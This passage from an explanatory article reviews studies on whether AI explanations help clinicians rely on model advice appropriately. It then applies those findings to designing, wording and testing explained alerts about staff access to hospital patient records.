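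#### Measuring appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each participant moved toward the model's estimate, a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first says 180 days, sees the model's estimate of 200 and settles on 190 has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who copies it. The average was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

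The weight of advice measures how much people relied on the model. To judge whether they should have, Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether the model's estimate or the sonographer's was closer to the truth. Suppose the true age is 198 days, the model's estimate is 200 and the sonographer's is 180. The model's estimate is closer, so using it is appropriate and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the model's estimate were 230, using it would be over-reliance.

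By this definition, participants relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Participants who copied every estimate would have had an average error of 9.4 days instead of 14.3, so almost anything that increased reliance in this experiment would have improved accuracy.

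#### Experiments with only correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. All the advice was correct, so relying on it more could only help. Some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 points among emergency and internal medicine doctors and by 3.4 points among radiologists.

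Only the first increase was statistically significant, and the paper's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. That would require a direct test of the gap between 5.7 and 3.4, which the researchers' reported model doesn't include.

The experiment also varied whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or a radiologist. In the researchers' model, the mark multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for advice labeled as a radiologist's and by about 1.3 for advice labeled as an AI's. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that marks are especially useful for AI advice.

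The marks also pointed to evidence of disease, so they were more like a link to the patient's last appointment than like a SHAP bar. Because the advice was always right, the experiment can't show whether a misplaced mark would have misled the doctors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, so it has the same limitation.

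### When the advice is wrong

One hope for explanations is that they help people notice a model's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by giving clinicians two correct drug recommendations for every wrong one. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes;
- four features from the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction;
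- relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug that clinician chose.

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
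| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any recommendation, clinicians' average score was 0.357. A wrong recommendation explained by a list of patient features lowered it significantly, to 0.262. A wrong recommendation with no explanation lowered it to 0.298, so most of the drop occurred even without the list. The remaining difference of 0.036 could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the list did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not show that the list made the advice more harmful.

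The feature list is the closest of the three to a SHAP explanation. Clinicians shown prescribing rules did best on average when the advice was wrong, perhaps because they could compare the rules with the patient's history and see that the recommended drug did not fit. That difference could also be due to chance.

Chanda and colleagues also looked separately at images their system had diagnosed wrongly. Clinicians agreed with 63% of these diagnoses without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 1-point decrease to an 11-point increase. Explanations probably didn't help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses, and they may have made the diagnoses more persuasive.

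A model's consistent errors should be easier to catch if its explanations reveal the pattern. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see AI diagnoses with or without explanations that highlighted parts of a medical image. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over working unaided, though part of that gain came from the predictions themselves.

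University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that deliberately biased models seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy. The explanations showed that these models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover their accuracy.

To catch such an error, a clinician has to notice which part of the image the model used, realise that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction. A reviewer would have to do the same for an access alert whose main reason was "agency nurse".

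### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences that refer to what is visible in the image. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with a bare prediction, a heat map and a set of similar images. In the study, 153 primary care doctors each named up to three possible skin conditions for each of 12 photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

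Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy with the written explanation could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 points lower to 4 points higher than with the prediction alone.

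Doctors seemed better at judging how sure to be when they had an AI prediction with a written explanation. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The same ability would help a privacy officer see which cases need more investigation. The explanation may have helped the doctors, but because the reported comparison is with no AI, the prediction itself may have produced some or all of the improvement.

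Xu and colleagues also conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Counting how often doctors switched to the AI's wrong answer would be a better test.

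Half the doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Among those with written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 points, or three or four people in groups of about 19. The order did not significantly change final accuracy.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some had no AI help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists with the step-by-step version were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis.

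However, the step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain version. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every version was equally right or wrong. But dropping cases also makes a real effect harder to detect, so this second analysis does not rule one out.

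Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise errors. Their figures support this only when it is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed 63–80% of wrong diagnoses at the top of that list, but about 30% of wrong ones with step-by-step reasoning. They followed 25–31% of wrong ones when given a plain diagnosis with almost no explanation, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors than the plain diagnosis did. It seems to have helped mainly by giving them more correct diagnoses and making them more willing to accept those.

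Clinicians can still rely on wrong advice when a model cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about dermatology questions using a language model that cited passages from its sources. Some of its answers and citations were wrong, and the physicians had not been told this in the invitation. The model made physicians more accurate overall but led some to rely on wrong answers.

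### Alerts during patient care

In the experiments so far, clinicians were expecting advice on a case they had already opened. An alert instead interrupts other work, and the clinician first has to decide whether it deserves attention. One example is Prescience, a system by Lundberg and colleagues that uses SHAP. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, it uses standard operating-room sensors to predict hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood, and lists the factors behind the risk.

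If anaesthetists anticipated more cases of hypoxaemia with Prescience than with their usual monitors, the risk estimate alone could account for the improvement. Such a comparison can justify using the system, but showing that its explanations improve decisions also requires a condition in which anaesthetists see the risk estimate without the explanations.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report that SHAP has become the most common explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesia, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate the explanations.

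The same difficulty affects research on alerts in daily use. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, including one of a sepsis alert built into a hospital's record system. The sepsis researchers measured how often staff acted on the alert, whether they completed screening and started the treatment protocol, and deaths adjusted for patients' risk. These outcomes matter more to a hospital than ratings of trust, but they can't isolate the effect of the alert's explanations from that of the alert itself, the treatment protocol and everything else around it.

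In the review, 53 studies examined explanations or how the AI communicated uncertainty, and 38 of them reported that features such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some explanations increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI. At least seven studies reported both, since the two counts add up to 60. The 38 favourable results don't measure how often an explanation beats a bare prediction, because they include studies of confidence scores and many of the review's comparisons were with clinicians working without AI.

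Administrative work resembles access review more than diagnosis does, but only 11 of the 140 studies covered administration and documentation. In these, software drafted notes or proposed billing codes, and a person checked them before signing off. In one long study, coding specialists treated the software's suggestions as a "rough draft" and remained fully responsible for the result. A privacy officer could likewise treat an alert's explanation as a draft that still needs checking. Only 4 of the 11 studies compared the software's output with a correct answer, so the group offers little evidence on whether such checking works.

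### Judging a colleague's access

The clinical results come mostly from settings where the AI was usually right, while most access alerts are probably false. Xu and colleagues showed why this difference matters in an experiment that asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from moles. The AI was right 83% of the time.

| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
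|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanation's net effect in points is

4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

When the AI is right 83% of the time, the explanation improves accuracy by about 3 points. The explanation has no net effect when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and below that it reduces accuracy. If the AI were right only 4% of the time, as with the alerts in the earlier example, the reduction would be about 6 points.

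These figures can't predict what would happen in a privacy office, because reviewers who know that most alerts are false would probably rely on the alerts less than the public relied on a usually correct AI. But the calculation shows why a benefit found with mostly correct advice may not carry over to access alerts, even if people respond to the explanations in the same way.

A persuasive explanation does less damage if the reviewer treats the alert as a reason to open an inquiry, not as a finding of snooping. Describing the access as "unusual" in the explanation encourages this better than describing it as "suspicious".

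Knowledge of the work probably also matters. In Xu and colleagues' study, medical students depended on the AI more than practising doctors did. Similarly, "opened at 3 a.m." could sound more incriminating to a privacy officer than to the ward manager, who knows the ward's work. But the manager may want to protect a colleague or may already dislike them, and the clinicians in these experiments had no such personal stake.

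Doctors can diagnose a patient before they see the AI's answer, but a privacy officer usually examines an access only because the software flagged it, so the officer already knows that the software found something unusual. The officer could still read the facts of the access and write down what would explain it before seeing which features raised the score. None of the clinical experiments tested that sequence on alerts about a colleague.

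## Designing and testing an explained alert

The first step in designing an access alert is to decide what its reader has to do. A reviewer sorting alerts has to choose which to close and which to investigate. Before questioning a colleague, the reviewer needs a specific question to ask. A clinician answering an accusation needs to know which access the hospital means and what evidence would settle the matter. SHAP attributions may help with sorting, but they add little to the other two tasks unless the hospital treats the score as evidence.

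### What to put in the alert

| Content | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the access | Viewed blood results for 14 minutes at 3:10 a.m. | Everyone |
| Recorded care link | No appointment since 25 March | Everyone |
| Comparison group | All accesses in the past 90 days | Reviewer |
| Attributions | Time since discharge, then the hour | Reviewer; clinician on request |
| Precision | 4 of 104 investigated alerts were justified | Reviewer and manager |
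| Limits of the log | No record of phone calls | Everyone |

The facts should come before the attributions, and the score can go behind a link so that nobody mistakes a value such as 0.71 for a probability. The precision figure should come from alerts that somebody investigated fully. Showing this figure may tempt reviewers to close every alert unread, but without it they may assume that most alerts are right.

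For the nurse who opened a record 40 days after the patient went home, the reviewer's alert might look like this:

> **Access to check: 4 May, 3:10 a.m.** A nurse from Ward 6 viewed a patient's blood results and discharge letter for 14 minutes and changed nothing. The patient had gone home on 25 March. We found no appointment, visit, order or note since then that links the patient to the nurse or the nurse's usual working group, but we did not search phone records or last-minute shift changes. Compared with all accesses in the past 90 days, this one was unusual mainly because of the time since discharge (40 days), then the hour, then the length of the session. These facts do not show why the nurse opened the record. Of 104 alerts investigated so far, 4 involved improper access. The next step is to ask the ward manager whether the nurse was on duty and whether anyone had asked for these results.

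The hospital should contact the nurse only if these checks fail to explain the access. If it wrote to the clinician after every alert, about 100 of the 104 would have to defend legitimate work. The message could read:

> At 3:10 a.m. on 4 May, you opened a patient's record from a computer on Ward 6 and viewed blood results and a discharge letter. The secure link shows which patient. We checked the appointments, visits, orders and notes, and asked your manager, but have not found a work-related reason for this access. We have not concluded that you did anything wrong. Please tell us by 18 May why you opened the record, whether any of these details are incorrect, and who could confirm your account. You can ask for the full log entries and for an explanation of how our software selected this access. You can bring a colleague or union representative to any meeting. If you disagree with our decision,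 someone who took no part in it will review the case.

The message uses an open question because a list of possible reasons could help someone without a good reason invent one. It gives the nurse enough detail to remember the night or spot a mistake, such as a colleague using a computer the nurse had left logged in.

### Charts, sentences and rules

Research gives some support to writing explanations as sentences. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, asked 94 members of the public and 69 medical students to rate explanations of a cancer-risk calculator. Everyone saw SHAP charts, along with either charts or sentences from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature to a baseline value and measures how far the output changes. In the earlier invented session, Occlusion-1 would give the outside provider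 0.58, the true difference that provider made, instead of SHAP's 0.358.

| Average rating of own understanding (0–10) | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

When both methods used charts, neither group understood one method significantly better than the other. Sentences did significantly better than SHAP charts in both groups. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than the attribution method. The public's ratings fit that conclusion, but the students understood the Occlusion-1 charts about as well as the sentences, and they trusted those charts significantly more than SHAP's. The experiment also didn't test SHAP explanations in sentences, because the researchers saw no short wording that would represent SHAP fairly. It therefore can't show whether sentences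 would make SHAP easier to understand.

Clinicians tend to prefer attributions to other kinds of explanation. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three explanations of a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. One gave attributions, calculated with Integrated Gradients rather than SHAP. Another was a counterfactual, which showed changes that would bring the patient below the high-risk level. The third was a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. Attributions had the largest positive effects on trust, on understanding of the model and of the explanation, and on which features participants considered important.

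However, the attribution display included every feature that appeared in the other two. It listed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the others, so it may have done better partly because it contained more information. Nearly half the participants preferred to see several types together.

The heart specialists and nurses in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* had similar preferences. Ten of the 15 ranked the rule last, and ten found it too simple because it used only two blood values. Eight wanted to combine explanations, for instance a SHAP chart on the first screen and the what-if cases one click away. Some also asked for normal ranges beside the values. In an access alert, the equivalent would be a note on how soon after discharge Ward 6 staff usually stop opening a patient's record.

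These preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation prevents mistakes. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians judged predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, with three kinds of explanation for each patient. They preferred SHAP for its simplicity. They also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the high agreement.

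### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn attributions into readable sentences, but it can also misstate them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five models on 400 unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan, giving each model the three largest SHAP values behind each decision. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the direction of a feature's effect right 98.6% of the time, while the worst, GPT-4o mini, did so 71.2% of the time. If the errors were independent, about 4% of the best model's summaries would contain at least one wrong direction, compared with about 64% of the worst model's.

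In 86% of these errors, the model turned a fact in the person's favour into a reason against them. An access summary could present a nurse's regular work on a ward as suspicious when it had lowered the score. The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In data on employee turnover, one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely to have experience in this range, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women and 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex would not fix this, because the model misread the length of experience.

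Software can check a summary against the numbers in three steps:

1. A second language model reads the summary without seeing the SHAP table and lists each feature's rank, direction and value.
2. An ordinary program compares that list with the table.
3. If they differ, the first model rewrites the summary, and the check starts again.

*How good is my story?* (2024) tested the first two steps on summaries written from deliberately shuffled SHAP values, and the check found errors in all of them. He and Martens (2026) added the rewriting in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. In the worst of their four batches of 100 summaries, 30 had errors. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, they reduced that number to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. Adding another model to advise on corrections did not help, and left 9 with errors.

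The checking model sometimes misreads a correct summary. He and Martens therefore had five models list the features and took the majority answer, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested as writers. Majority voting doesn't fix the check's other gaps. The check accepts a summary that leaves out a value, so "long after discharge" passes without the 40 days. It would also miss an invented motive, such as "which suggests personal curiosity", because a motive has no rank, direction or value in the table. With Isolation Forest, the program must also treat negative attributions as "more unusual", or it will reject correct summaries and accept reversed ones.

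Developers can limit what the model writes. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a system that gives the model only the prediction and SHAP results and tells it not to infer causes. Wang and colleagues recommend recording which SHAP values support each statement. This record would also help a hospital answer a challenge months later.

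Such summaries may appeal to clinicians whether or not they improve decisions. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, used a fixed structure and similar limits to explain heart-rhythm alerts. Eleven of 12 cardiologists said the explanations increased their trust, but the survey did not test their decisions.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did test decisions, but with language models as judges in place of human readers. The judges estimated how far forecasts of a household's electricity use would be from the truth, and were right 45.0% of the time with no summary, 47.9% with the correct summary and 45.8% with a summary written for a different forecast. None of these differences was significant. When the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs in another test,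 the judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a summary but only 15% with one. People may respond differently, but this result is a good reason to include corrupted data in a test with reviewers.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing any warning about unusual inputs separately, before the summary. An access alert could begin with "The patient's discharge date changed after we calculated this score."

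For most access alerts, the software can fill in a fixed sentence such as "This access was unusual mainly because of [feature] ([value])", so the hospital doesn't need a language model. If the developers have programmed it correctly, the sentence can't reverse the direction of a feature's effect or include a made-up motive.

### Setting up the test

A hospital should test the alert on closed cases before using it, because a misleading explanation on a live alert could contribute to a false accusation. Reviewers would receive each alert as they would at work and could request the rota, parts of the chart or the manager's answer from a prepared file. The test could measure how quickly an explanation leads them to useful evidence, which the fraud experiments could not measure.

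The test needs four arms:

| Arm | What reviewers see |
|---|---|
| Facts only | Access details and the search for a care link |
| Model-only | The same facts and the anomaly score |
| Explanation | The facts, the score and SHAP attributions |
| Placebo | The facts, the score and a list of trivial features |

Before the test starts, the hospital should specify that the main comparison is between the explanation arm and the model-only arm. An explanation taken from another alert would make a poor placebo, because reviewers would notice that its dates didn't match. True but trivial details, like those in the 2024 fraud experiment, are harder to dismiss. The facts-only arm shows whether the score itself helps or harms.

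The mix of cases should resemble the real queue, with perhaps 4 justified alerts in every 100. The false alerts should include some with persuasive explanations and some with data errors, such as an outdated job title. The cases should appear in random order. Bergomi and colleagues showed clinicians the correct predictions first, which could have led them to trust the later, wrong ones too much.

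Someone also has to establish the true reason for each access. Two investigators could do this independently from the rota, the chart and the employee's account, without seeing the score, the explanation or the original decision. A third could settle disagreements. Some cases will remain unclear, and the hospital should report them separately instead of counting them as innocent.

The main outcomes are:

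- accuracy, reported separately for justified and false alerts;
- reliance on wrong alerts, measured as the share of false alerts that reviewers uphold;
- the time from opening the alert to the final decision, including the search for evidence;
- confidence in each decision, compared with whether it was right.

Reviewers should also write down their reason for each decision so that the investigators can compare it with the true reason. The investigators should count a decision as wrong only if it is still wrong after the reviewer has finished looking for evidence.

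### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose reviewers are right in 80% of cases with the model-only alert and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 85% with explanations. If every review were independent, each arm would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point rise.

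Reviews by the same person are not independent, because some reviewers are better than others. Assigning whole reviewers to arms therefore requires more reviews. The number to multiply by is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cases per reviewer − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how much more alike results from the same reviewer are than results from different reviewers. If each reviewer sees 90 cases and the correlation is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78. Each arm then needs about 2,500 reviews from 28 reviewers, for a total of 112 reviewers across the four arms. A correlation of 0.05 would raise this to about 4,900 reviews and 55 reviewers per arm. Rago and colleagues used the same formula with two ratings per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, which gives a design effect of only 1.2.

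Having each reviewer work in all four arms would require fewer people. But a reviewer who has seen SHAP highlight discharge dates may keep checking them when they no longer see the explanation, which would make the arms look more alike than they are.

Each of the 28 reviewers in an arm should judge a different set of 90 cases, and every arm should use the same 28 sets. Differences in difficulty between the sets then cancel out when the arms are compared. If all the reviewers judged one set of 90, the whole test would include only three or four justified alerts.

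Even with 2,520 cases, only about 100 would be justified. If reviewers caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, too wide to reliably detect a five-point change in that rate. Detecting that change would take at least 900 justified alerts per arm, or 22,500 alerts in all at this base rate. Several hospitals could pool their confirmed cases for a separate test with a higher share of justified alerts, though reviewers may behave differently when snooping is common.

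Most hospitals have too few privacy staff to run the main test alone and would need to run it jointly with other hospitals. A single hospital can still run a smaller pilot to find confusing wording and measure review times, but if the pilot finds no difference in accuracy, the hospital shouldn't treat that as proof that explanations are harmless.

### Checking that readers understand

A comprehension check has to ask what an attribution means, because people can often pick out the largest attribution without understanding it. In the experiment by Rago and colleagues, 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four explanations. But when they had to choose the right definition of a SHAP value from four options, both groups scored about what guessing would give.

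Reviewers could answer a few questions about a sample alert before they start and again some months later:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation make it more likely that the nurse had no good reason? | It can't show that by itself |
| What is "unusual" compared with? | All accesses in the past 90 days |
| Would the software still have flagged this access during the day? | Nobody can tell without running the detector again |

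If many reviewers get a question wrong, the hospital should first change the wording of the alert. Training may also help, but the hospital should check whether it worked. The nurses in the scheduling study by Shia and colleagues had an hour of training, but nobody tested their understanding afterwards.

### Contesting an alert

A clinician should be able to challenge the facts, the reviewer's conclusion or the use of the score, and each challenge needs a different response. A wrong discharge date, for example, means correcting the data and rerunning the detector. If the clinician disputes the conclusion, someone who was not involved in the first decision should review the evidence, preferably before reading the first reviewer's notes.

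The hospital should save the detector's version, the input values, the background data and the SHAP settings with every alert so that it can reproduce the score if the clinician challenges it. When a challenge succeeds, the hospital should correct the alert's outcome everywhere it appears, including in the data used to train later versions. Otherwise a cleared alert could raise the score of the clinician's next access.

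### Watching for failure after launch

The number of justified alerts is a poor monthly measure because it is so small. With an average of 4 a month, chance alone would usually produce anything from 1 to 8. Other signs appear sooner:

| Sign | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Reviewers close most alerts within seconds | They no longer read them |
| Written reasons repeat the attributions | Reviewers treat "unusual" as proof |
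| Agency or night staff receive far more alerts | The detector penalises a way of working |
| More clinicians successfully contest alerts | The data are wrong, or reviewers decide too early |
| The main reasons change after an update | The vendor has changed the model or the background data |

None of these proves that the explanations are at fault. For example, agency staff might receive more alerts because the rota system doesn't record their shifts. The hospital can investigate by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of closed and upheld alerts without seeing the first decision. It should also check some accesses that the detector didn't flag, although a small sample will rarely contain a missed case.

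The hospital can keep measuring the effect of the attributions by leaving them out of a random tenth of alerts. If reviewers take longer or uphold more false alerts when they see the attributions, without catching more real cases, the hospital should remove them and show only the facts of the access.
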